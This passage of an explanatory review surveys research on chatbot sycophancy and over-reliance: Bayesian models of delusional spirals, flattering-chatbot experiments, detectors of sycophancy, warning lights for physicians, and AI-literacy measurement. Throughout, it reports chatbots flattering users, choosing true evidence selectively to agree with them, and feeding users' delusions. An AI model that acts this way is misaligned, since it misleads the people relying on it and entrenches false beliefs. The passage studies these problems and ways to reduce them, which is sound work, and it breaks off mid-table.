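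Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a closely related idea on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had three rounds to guess the rule behind them, with an AI supplying a new example after each guess. The rule was that all three numbers were even. If someone guessed "increases by two", 8, 10, 12 would fit the guess, but 2, 8, 14 would show that it was wrong. When the AI gave random examples that followed the rule, 29.5% of participants found it. Only 5.9% did with GPT-5.1 behaving as usual, compared with 8.4% with an AI instructed to confirm their guesses. So an ordinary chatbot, with no instruction to flatter, hindered people about as much as one designed to agree with them. But Batista and Griffiths's explanation assumes that users don't know the examples are skewed towards their guesses, and people who know this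 might ask for examples that could prove them wrong.

### When the user knows about the flattery

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user that knowledge. Their informed user knows exactly how the bot flatters but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about vaccines and the bot together.

Suppose Marta says vaccines are dangerous and the bot agrees. She puts the average chance that it was flattering her at one half. Such a bot would agree 80% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 70% of the time if they were safe, so its agreement is weak evidence. Her belief rises from 50% to only about 53%, whereas the uninformed Marta's rose to 60%. If the bot contradicts her, flattery can't explain the reply, so she gives it full weight and her belief drops to 40%.

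She also learns about the bot. If she keeps voicing the falsehood and the bot agrees every time, her belief rises towards 60% but never passes it, because the constant agreement convinces her that the bot is a flatterer. A bot can mislead her badly only if it is honest some of the time. Its honest replies lead her to trust it, a few of them happen to support the falsehood, and she then mistakes some of its flattery for evidence.

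In the simulations, spirals became much rarer at every value of π once the user knew about flattery. They were still significantly more common than with an honest bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but declined from about 0.6 upwards, where flattery was frequent enough to spot quickly. The researchers roughly estimate that π is between 0.5 and 0.7 for real chatbots.

They also tested a truthful bot, which never invents anything but, when it flatters, chooses whichever of its two true pieces of evidence suits the user better. When Marta voices the falsehood, at least one of the two pieces will support her 64% of the time, whereas an honest bot would support her 40% of the time. Truthfulness reduced spirals among uninformed users but did not eliminate them. Developers therefore may not fix both faults by making chatbots cite reliable sources, because a chatbot can mislead people with accurate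 citations if it leaves out the ones they would not like.

Among informed users, the flattering bot that told only the truth caused more spirals than the one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth is harder to detect. A bot that can invent evidence agrees every time it flatters, but a truthful one sometimes has nothing agreeable to report and has to contradict the user, which looks like honesty. The truthful bot's agreement also carries some information, so Marta is right to give it some weight. One agreeing reply would raise her confidence from 50% to about 58%.

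The researchers compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can win more convictions even from a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor commissions tests that incriminate every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The tests incriminate 60% of all defendants. Half of those are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone the tests incriminate, which is twice the number of guilty defendants. The judge reasons correctly and could do better only by getting evidence from someone else.

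### How far the model supports each side

One fair argument for changing the model is that full knowledge of flattery did not remove its effect, even on an idealised user who never reasons badly. Chandra and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns would probably reduce spirals but not eliminate them, and that developers should address sycophancy directly. They add that even a small increase in risk matters when chatbots have so many users, since one in a thousand of a billion people is a million.

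But the mathematical model supports teaching users at least as strongly as it supports changing the chatbot. Probability theory implies that a user who starts at even odds and understands the bot correctly can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the rates of flattery she considers possible. An uninformed user facing a constant flatterer does so in half of conversations.

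No real campaign could turn people into the model's informed user, though. That user remembers every reply, knows how often honest evidence misleads, and works out how often the bot flatters her as she goes. In the terms used here, she has general knowledge and near-perfect recognition, and she takes no pleasure in praise. A person who has watched a two-minute video about sycophancy has only some of that general knowledge.

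The model also leaves out most of what flattering chatbots do in long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the chat logs of people who had gone through delusional spirals, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas were of great importance. Such praise gives people a reason to want a theory to be true without giving them any evidence that it is. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two users whose spirals became widely known, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but carried on.

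Some of the omissions make the model too pessimistic. Its user hears about vaccines only from the bot for 100 rounds, while real people have doctors, friends and newspapers. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagree with an AI usually keep their own opinion, even when the AI is right. Someone that stubborn gives a chatbot's evidence less weight than a Bayesian would, and so might take longer to spiral. The model's ideal reasoner therefore isn't quite the upper limit on human robustness that Chandra and colleagues describe.

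### A flattering chatbot that improved decisions

The most serious objection to changing the model is that flattering chatbots may do more good than harm in ordinary use. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked about 1,500 Americans to make ten decisions each, drawn from 30 kinds. Some had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on the person's values, such as how much money to share with a stranger. After participants said which way they were leaning, the researchers randomly assigned them to decide alone, chat with an ordinary AI for about three minutes, or chat with one instructed to be more supportive. Because some people decided alone, the researchers could compare flattering advice with no advice, which Cheng and colleagues could not do.

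On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported what the person was already inclined to do. Yet people leaning in opposite directions ended up closer together, by 0.22 of a standard deviation, or about a fifth of the original gap. If they had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, they should have ended up further apart. On questions with a right answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 of a standard deviation. Of the 249 experts the researchers asked to predict how a sycophantic chatbot would affect the gap, 82% expected it to widen.

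Extra flattery still did some harm, because it cancelled most of the benefit of the advice. The more supportive chatbot raised favourable considerations 77% of the time, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as with no chatbot. Decisions were therefore no more extreme than they would have been without the chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn things from the chatbot and allow for its bias. They show how this could work in a model where two users start with opposite views and each consults an AI that knows something useful but shifts its answer towards the user's opinion. The gap between the two users changes by

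w × [2 × (actual flattery − expected flattery) − original gap]

where w is the weight that they give to the AI's message. Say the original gap is 2 and w is 0.5. If users expect exactly as much flattery as they get, they subtract it, and the gap shrinks by 1 however much the AI flatters. If the AI flatters by 0.5 more than they expect, the gap shrinks by only 0.5. If it flatters by 1.2 and they expect none, the gap grows by 0.2.

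If this is right, people need a realistic idea of how much a chatbot flatters, which teaching could provide. People who used AI at least weekly did benefit more, as one would expect if people learn from experience to allow for flattery. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test what anyone knew about sycophancy, and frequent users differ from other people in many ways.

The results are also hard to apply to Marta's quarrel. The conversations lasted at most four minutes and mostly concerned small sums of money or hypothetical choices, which matter little to most people's self-respect. The chatbot also had knowledge that participants lacked, such as how to combine probabilities. Its only information about Marta's sister comes from Marta, so it has less to offer her to offset the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identity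 is at stake, and cite the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied. The two papers are compatible if chatbots tend to help where they have independent information and to harm where they mostly repeat the user's own account.

### Whether companies have a reason to change

Changing the model depends on companies being willing to do it, and Cheng and colleagues doubt that they will be. Their participants rated flattering replies as 9% to 15% better than critical ones, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. A company that made its chatbot less flattering might lose users to competitors whose chatbots still flatter. The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and call for regulation.

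Conlon and Schwardmann's results are less worrying. Their participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. When the researchers put the same questions to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026, every model favoured the user's side, but they found no upward trend since 2024. People seem to prefer some flattery to criticism, but not to want more than they already get. If so, competition gives companies little reason to make chatbots either more or less flattering.

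Users' habits may add to the pressure. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that earns nothing from agreement itself and only wants its AI to look as reliable as its advertising claims. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best by telling people what they already believe, at least some of the time, because they are less likely to check. This is a problem for teachers, because "look it up if it surprises you" is natural advice to give. Checking all answers at the same rate doesn't produce honesty either, because the company then does best by exaggerating in the opposite direction. In this model, no pattern of checking makes truthful answers the best policy, which suggests that educated users can't keep companies honest by themselves.

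### How much developers have achieved

Developers who want to reduce flattery can make progress. In a study of conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy as Opus 4.6 when people asked for guidance about relationships. The company had added training data on such conversations, and sycophancy also fell on other subjects. A lesson that halved people's susceptibility to flattery would be remarkable, and it would reach only the people who took it, whereas a change to the model reaches everyone who uses it.

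A good deal of flattery remained. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in guidance conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Nobody can look up the right answer on these subjects, and the people having the spiritual conversations may include some of those most at risk of a delusional spiral.

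Sycophancy also seems to have deeper causes than Schneier suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced it through every major stage of training in three open models. It was usually well established once the models had learnt from text and from examples of good answers, before they had learnt anything from people's preferences. Companies can still choose to work on it, but to get rid of it they would have to start with the choice of training text, because ignoring users' thumbs-up ratings wouldn't be enough.

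Developers can also overcorrect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a chatbot against sycophancy can make it hold on to its mistakes when a user rightly points them out. Marta would be no better off with a chatbot that insisted on its made-up 21-day deadline after she had found the real one.

Reducing a chatbot's flattery without eliminating it can increase the risk to people who already know about flattery. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, any reduction helps uninformed users. But if a bot that flatters 80% of the time improves to 40%, informed users become somewhat more likely to spiral, because enough of the replies are now honest for them to mistake the flattery for evidence. Their risk is still far below that of uninformed users. As chatbots become less sycophantic, though, people will find the remaining flattery harder to recognise,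 and general lessons about obvious flattery will help them less.

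## The case for help at the moment of use

Marta knew that chatbots make things up, and she still copied the 21-day deadline into her letter. People who favour help at the moment of use think most failures are like this. Users have to remember a general warning while thinking about something else, such as a problem with their landlord. Even if they remember it, the warning applies equally to every answer. If Marta knew that a tenth of a chatbot's answers were wrong, she still wouldn't know which ones. Chandra and colleagues modelled an ideal user who had the same problem with flattery. Supporters therefore think help should come with the answer and preferably be specific to it.

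People can overlook errors even when spotting them takes no special knowledge. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed participants some wrong answers that contradicted themselves. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants still agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

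Training doesn't seem to be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which physicians with 20 hours of AI training reasoned worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research finding that, in medicine generally, prompts at the moment of diagnosis have improved accuracy more than lessons about bias have.

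### Making people think first

Such prompts are a kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before accepting an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested it before chatbots were common. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to commit to an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

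When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing closed a little under half of the gap caused by the bad advice.

Over all the questions, though, forcing barely changed accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Those figures imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so a small loss on the right ones cancelled most of the large gain on the wrong ones. Forcing is therefore most useful where the AI is often wrong or where its errors do serious harm.

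Committing to an answer first also requires having one, so it suits a physician with a diagnosis in mind better than Marta, who asked about her deposit because she didn't know the law. Berger and colleagues found that people who do have an opinion tend to keep it, even when the AI is right.

More recent designs ask users to question the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, with deliberate errors in three of the tasks. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Over-reliance was lowest with the assumption questions, and significantly lower than with the "what if" questions, but no version differed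 significantly from asking no questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group also gave less accurate feedback than the group with no questions. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, so their impressions are a poor guide to which prompts work.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A second approach uses the probability that a language model assigns to each word it produces. A designer can shade the improbable words to show users where the output is uncertain. If the model gave the "21" in Marta's deadline a probability of 0.4, its uncertainty score would be 1 − 0.4, or 60%, and "21" would appear in red. This would help if the other likely options were 14 and 30 days. But the probability can also be split between "usually" and "often", where the choice hardly matters, and a model can assign a high probability to something false.

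Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared unmarked answers with answers marked for uncertainty in three ways. Each of the 192 participants judged eight answers to hard medical questions, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw shading on individual words.

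Shading made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (89% instead of 83%) and when it was wrong (57% instead of 52%). Perhaps they took the unshaded words as confirmed, though we can't tell from the experiment. Scores for each step made people check other sources less often. They clicked on links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% when there were no marks, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that people found the scores clear enough to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, their confidence in the scores was misplaced, because accuracy was no better, at 62% to 66% in all four groups.

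The scores came from the same model as the answers, and models tend to be overconfident. Someone who relies on these scores instead of a web search replaces an independent check with one that will often share the original mistake.

### Three aids compared

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a reminder to verify advice with two more elaborate aids. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, read advice generated by GPT-4o, and then answered again. Some saw the advice unchanged. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was high, or with the final answer removed so that they had to work it out from the reasoning.

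The table shows how often people who initially disagreed with the AI relied on it for the LSAT questions, where half of the advice was wrong. The last two columns give discrimination and threshold, calculated from these rates with the earlier formulas.

| Advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
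| With doubtful words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| With the answer left out | 37% | 42% | 0.53 | +0.06 |

Highlighting cut over-reliance by 18 points but raised under-reliance by 14, so it mostly made people more suspicious. Leaving out the answer also reduced over-reliance and raised under-reliance, with a somewhat better balance between the two. Only the reminder, the easiest of the three aids to provide, reduced both errors.

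It's odd that the reminder worked, because the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so participants could only check an answer by thinking again. The result is also fragile. Each participant answered only two LSAT questions, and the improvement in the balance between good and bad reliance was only just significant (p = 0.04) in a study that made many comparisons. The reminder didn't significantly improve that balance in the bean task, and none of the aids significantly improved people's final accuracy in either task.

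In the bean task, one aid left out the AI's final number, so readers had to calculate it from the AI's reasoning. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, over-reliance fell from 85% to 57%, but under-reliance rose from 9% to 33%. Bo and colleagues think many people ignored the advice because the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

All participants, including those who saw plain advice, first answered on their own, which is already a form of cognitive forcing. The aids might have a larger effect on people who go straight to the chatbot, or those people might ignore the aids.

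*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same difficulty when it varied the detail and explanation that accompanied suggestions from an AI with 75% accuracy. The variations changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they separated good advice from bad. Overall, participants rejected 28% of its right suggestions and 39% of its wrong ones.

### Showing sources

Unlike the other aids, links to sources give users evidence from outside the model. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The table shows the share of answers that people accepted.

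| Answer shown with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation only | 78% | 83% |
| Links only | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links helped people tell the two apart, so they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Since chatbots nearly always explain their answers, the most realistic comparison is between the second and fourth rows, where links reduced over-reliance by about 6 points.

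The benefit would probably be larger if more people opened the links, since 189 of the 308 participants never did. When participants opened a link attached to a wrong answer, they ended up with the right one 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't, although people who open links may also be more careful in general. Some participants said that just seeing links made an answer more credible. This is a risk outside the laboratory, because the links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, whereas chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support the claim.

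Links are also less useful against flattery, because a chatbot can still choose accurate sources that support the user's view. And some questions, such as whether Marta's sister was rude, have no source to check.

### A traffic light for physicians

The most promising recent trial tested warnings specific to each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, to work with or without these warnings. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations.

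When physicians in the treatment group opened a recommendation, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. With it came a numerical rating of that specific recommendation and a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light's colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above this but below 100%, and green if it was exactly 100%, which required all three models to be completely certain. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95, 80 and 65 would average 80 and give a red light, while ratings of 98, 95 and 92 would average 95 and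 give an orange one.

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The warnings probably helped, but the effect could be anywhere from barely noticeable to large.

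This is good evidence that help at the moment of use can improve the work of people who have already been trained, but much weaker evidence that the physicians understood AI errors any better. Unlike their colleagues, they were given three models' assessment of the recommendation they were reading. A physician who knew nothing about hallucination could have scored higher by distrusting any recommendation with a red light. To find out whether the warnings improved insight, researchers could remove them and see whether the physicians still caught more errors. They could also show some physicians lights of random colours, which would separate the effect of the light's information from the effect of being told to pay attention.

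The physicians also received both cues together, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the reminder about ChatGPT's general accuracy. It is unclear from the composite score whether they accepted fewer wrong recommendations, rejected fewer right ones or simply wrote better lists of evidence.

### When the light is wrong

Half of the recommendations in the trial contained errors, which makes a warning light look more useful than it would be in everyday use. The earlier chatbot, for example, gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. A fairly good light might turn red for 8 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. A user who rejected every red answer would misjudge 11 answers, the 9 good ones rejected and the 2 bad ones accepted. A user who accepted everything would misjudge only 10. The rule from Peh and colleagues requires a warning to be nine times as likely for a wrong answer as for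 a right one, and this light is only eight times as likely to turn red.

The light becomes valuable if users treat red as a signal to look the answer up. With a reliable source, 17 look-ups would leave the user with 2 wrong answers. Finding all 10 errors without the light would take 100 look-ups. People have limited patience for checking, and warnings about specific answers are therefore most useful for showing them which ones to check. Advocates of general lessons also want people to check selectively, but they have no good way to achieve this.

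The two errors without a red light remain, and the user may now trust them more. This happens more often when the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they often do, and that more accurate models share more of their errors. In one set of questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have announced no connection. The panel in the physicians' trial included GPT-5.1, which rated recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1.

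Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well such a panel detects mistakes. A recommendation with an inserted mistake may contradict the answer all three models would have given on their own, so they are likely to rate it low. A mistake that a model makes naturally is plausible by that model's standards, and may be plausible by the others' standards too.

Expertise only partly protects physicians from a bad signal. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions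 were diagnoses, not confidence ratings, but a green light on a wrong diagnosis could mislead physicians in much the same way.

### What users can do themselves

Users can also change what they type. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements with the same content. They gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two other language models score the replies for sycophancy.

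Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Replies became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain, so "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement. Views stated in the first person also drew more than the same views attributed to "the user". Marta would therefore do better to ask "Should I cancel the visit?" than to say she is convinced she should.

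The researchers also had models turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rephrasing. A developer could build this step into a chatbot so that users wouldn't have to remember to rephrase their statements. Advice about phrasing has the same weakness as any general lesson, because people are least likely to ask an open question when they're angry and sure of themselves.

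These were single exchanges, using invented prompts that had no factually correct answer, and the scores depended heavily on which model did the grading. But phrasing also seems to affect factual accuracy. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients whose messages reflected a cognitive bias got less accurate diagnoses from six models. Changing the instructions to the model helped only a little, but adding a second model to do the reasoning restored most of the lost accuracy.

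A neutral question also can't correct a one-sided story, because the chatbot still has only Marta's account of the quarrel. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Anthropic advises users to use neutral language, check other sources, ask for accuracy, rephrase, start a new conversation and talk to someone they trust. Of these, only talking to someone she trusts might give Marta her sister's side.

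### Detecting flattery automatically

A warning about flattery would be the obvious counterpart to the one about errors. It would need a detector, which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to build in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*. They looked for one clear form of sycophancy, in which a model drops its own view because the user prefers the opposite. They first asked a model 30 times whether something was good or bad, and kept the topic only if at least 80% of the answers agreed. Then they asked again in new conversations, adding that the user preferred the other option but giving no reason. The 17 models changed sides between 5% and 56% of the time, and the more capable ones did so less often.

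The researchers trained detectors to recognise these reversals from the reply alone. On average, the best detector ranked a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors did barely better than chance on one recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They also did worse on model families they hadn't been trained on, though training on nine open models together raised the rate on OpenAI's models to 79%.

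Even a moderately good detector would raise many false alarms. The best detector on average classified about 62% of replies correctly when tested on equal numbers of sycophantic and other replies from OpenAI's models. If it were equally accurate on both kinds, and 12 in 100 replies were sycophantic, the rate Jiang and colleagues found for these models, it would flag about 7 of those 12 and 33 of the other 88. A user would see 40 warnings, 33 of them wrong, and would soon stop reading them.

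Real flattery may be easier to spot, since the researchers forbade the models to open with phrases such as "your preference is valid". But flattery was hardest to detect in the models that flattered least, so detection may get harder as developers reduce flattery. Jiang and colleagues intend their detectors to alert users, but they tested them only on text and showed nobody a warning. The study therefore can't show whether a warning would weaken the flattery's influence.

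Users can try a rough version of the same test by hand. Marta could open a new conversation, tell the story as her sister might, and ask the same question. If the chatbot then supports her sister, its earlier support for Marta was very little evidence that she was right.

### What the help costs

People tend to dislike the aids that help them. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants handled the AI's errors better with designs that they trusted less and were less keen to use. Bo and colleagues found that participants considered the advice less helpful with any of the three aids than without one. A company that adds such an aid could therefore lose users to one that doesn't, and developers who want to reduce flattery face the same problem.

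Help at the moment of use also takes time. In the bean task, leaving out the final answer nearly doubled the time people spent on advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate. For somebody who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day, a 30-second wait each time would add ten minutes. Supporters can fairly reply that designers could limit the interruption to questions about medicine, law or money, but the system would then have to identify when the stakes are high.

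Cognitive forcing may also most benefit people who already enjoy effortful thinking, who need it least. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed such thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both high and low scorers to find the right ingredient to remove. But only the high scorers became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

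Habituation is a more serious objection because the experiments were short. The physicians had one session of about 75 minutes, and participants in the study by Bo and colleagues typically finished in ten minutes. Most chatbots already carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes, and regular users no longer notice it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their reminder might wear off in the same way. They suggest varying the wording, or showing the reminder only where errors are especially likely. The second option would turn a general reminder into a case-specific warning, which requires someone to be able to predict the errors.

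Finally, people may come to depend on the aid. The participants who searched less when they saw a score for each step began doing so within eight questions. Relying on an aid is reasonable if it works and is always available, since it's better to catch an error with help than to miss it alone. But Marta uses several chatbots, and if she gets used to red lights in one, she may take their absence in another as a sign that nothing is wrong.

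## Do tests of insight predict what people do?

Marta's employer could find out whether its AI course worked by asking her how well she understands chatbots, giving her a test, or watching what she does when a chatbot gives her a wrong answer. All three views need a measure of this kind. Supporters of teaching have to show that lessons improve insight, supporters of changing the model have to show that people with good insight still go wrong, and designers of warnings have to know which users need them. The methods mostly disagree, so people can't simply use the cheapest one.

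### Asking people to rate themselves

Self-rating is the cheapest and most common method. *Beyond AI Literacy* builds on a 2024 review by Lintner, who found 16 scales of AI literacy, 13 of which relied on self-rating. The developers of one of the larger scales, the Meta AI Literacy Scale, wrote 60 items about AI literacy and 12 about psychological skills such as managing one's emotions, and collected answers from 300 German-speaking adults (*MAILS*, 2023).

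Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave a shorter scale to 288 Taiwanese teachers, who rated their agreement with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". Their answers were very consistent across items, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is perfect consistency. But this only shows that the items measure the same thing, which may be the teachers' confidence.

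The same teachers took a multiple-choice test. In one question, they chose the classroom task that called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The correlations between the teachers' self-ratings and their scores ran from 0.07 to 0.24, depending on the skills compared, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Imprecise scales can lower a correlation, but the usual correction for this raises the highest figure only to about 0.32, which is still low. The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' consistencies: 0.24 ÷ √(0.77 × 0.72).

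Of the 288 teachers, the researchers placed 43 in a group that overrated itself (high self-ratings but lower scores) and 59 in a group that underrated itself (low self-ratings but scores near the average). When they analysed teachers with and without earlier AI training separately, they found an overrating group only among those with training. Courses may raise confidence faster than knowledge, or confident teachers may be keener to take courses.

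This is a problem for anyone who judges a course by asking participants what they learned. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which 14 people completed MAILS before and after a programme on using AI as a thinking partner. Their ratings increased significantly on eight of nine parts of the scale. On items scored from 0 to 10, the average for applying AI rose from 6.1 to 8.8. Ratings alone can't distinguish new knowledge from new confidence. The gains may still be real, since a scale that ranks people badly can detect when one of them improves.

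Scores changed on every part of the scale except "persuasion literacy", whose three items come closer than the rest to measuring awareness of one's own susceptibility. Participants gave themselves 8.5 out of 10 on these items before the programme, so they had little room to improve. People who wrongly believe that an AI can't sway them would also give the same answers as people who believe this correctly.

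Questions about habits seem to predict behaviour better than questions about ability, perhaps because people know what they usually do better than how well they do it. According to *Beyond AI Literacy*, Lau and colleagues developed a 13-item scale about verifying AI output, wanting to understand it and reflecting on its use. Across six studies with 1,341 people, high scorers checked more often and in more ways, and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. Of the scales in the review, this one has the clearest link to behaviour, though the evidence concerns facts and not flattery.

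### Questions with right answers

Scored tests avoid the problem of people overrating themselves. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI, with an alpha of 0.80 among 355 students. In one question, an AI's summary of a research paper links screen time to shorter attention spans in children. The test-taker can accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, compare the summary with the original paper, or have another AI summarise the paper. In a pilot with 200 students, 72% answered correctly. The test covers hallucination reasonably well but has no question about flattery or about the test-taker's own susceptibility.

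*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) presents AICOS, a longer test with 51 questions, some of them on generative AI. Its developers later produced a 12-question version with norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, half of whom scored about 8 or more. *Beyond AI Literacy* collects the correlations between these tests and other measures.

| Measures compared | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
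| AICOS and another knowledge test | 514 | 0.58 |
| AICOS and MAILS self-ratings | 514 | 0.04 |
| Short AICOS and short MAILS | 2,131 | 0.05 |
| An older knowledge test and MAILS | 120 | 0.21 |

Scores on knowledge tests correlate fairly well with each other but hardly at all with self-ratings. Pooling the last three rows gives a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.16). All three results come from one research programme, and the largest study, whose reported correlation and significance level are inconsistent, has 77% of the weight. A class described in *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) showed a negative correlation (−0.39) between self-rated literacy and scores on a five-question test, but the significance level implies only about a dozen students, so chance could easily explain the result.

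Jin and colleagues also tested whether GLAT scores and self-rated skill with ChatGPT predicted how well people worked with a chatbot. They had 83 students with healthcare backgrounds complete both measures and then interpret charts with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did 0.22 of a standard deviation better with the chatbot, after adjustment for their skill at reading charts and their score without help. Higher self-rated skill was associated with slightly worse performance (−0.16), but this result was not statistically significant.

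This favours tests over self-ratings, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.04), and skill at reading charts mattered more than knowledge of AI. The researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's answers and had built it to make few. A student who scored well on GLAT may have written better questions and still accepted every mistake. None of these studies gave people a knowledge test and then counted how many wrong chatbot answers they accepted.

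### Knowing when one is wrong

A person can pass a quiz about hallucination and still be certain of an answer that a chatbot has just invented. Calibration tasks can detect this by comparing people's confidence with their accuracy. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues ran two such experiments with 20 LSAT logic problems (*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, 2024). Participants saw each problem beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, had to send at least one message about it, and rated their confidence in their answer. At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 they got right.

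The first experiment had 246 participants, who all used ChatGPT. The second had 452, some of whom worked without AI, and it offered a 50 pence bonus for an accurate estimate.

| Group | Right answers | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
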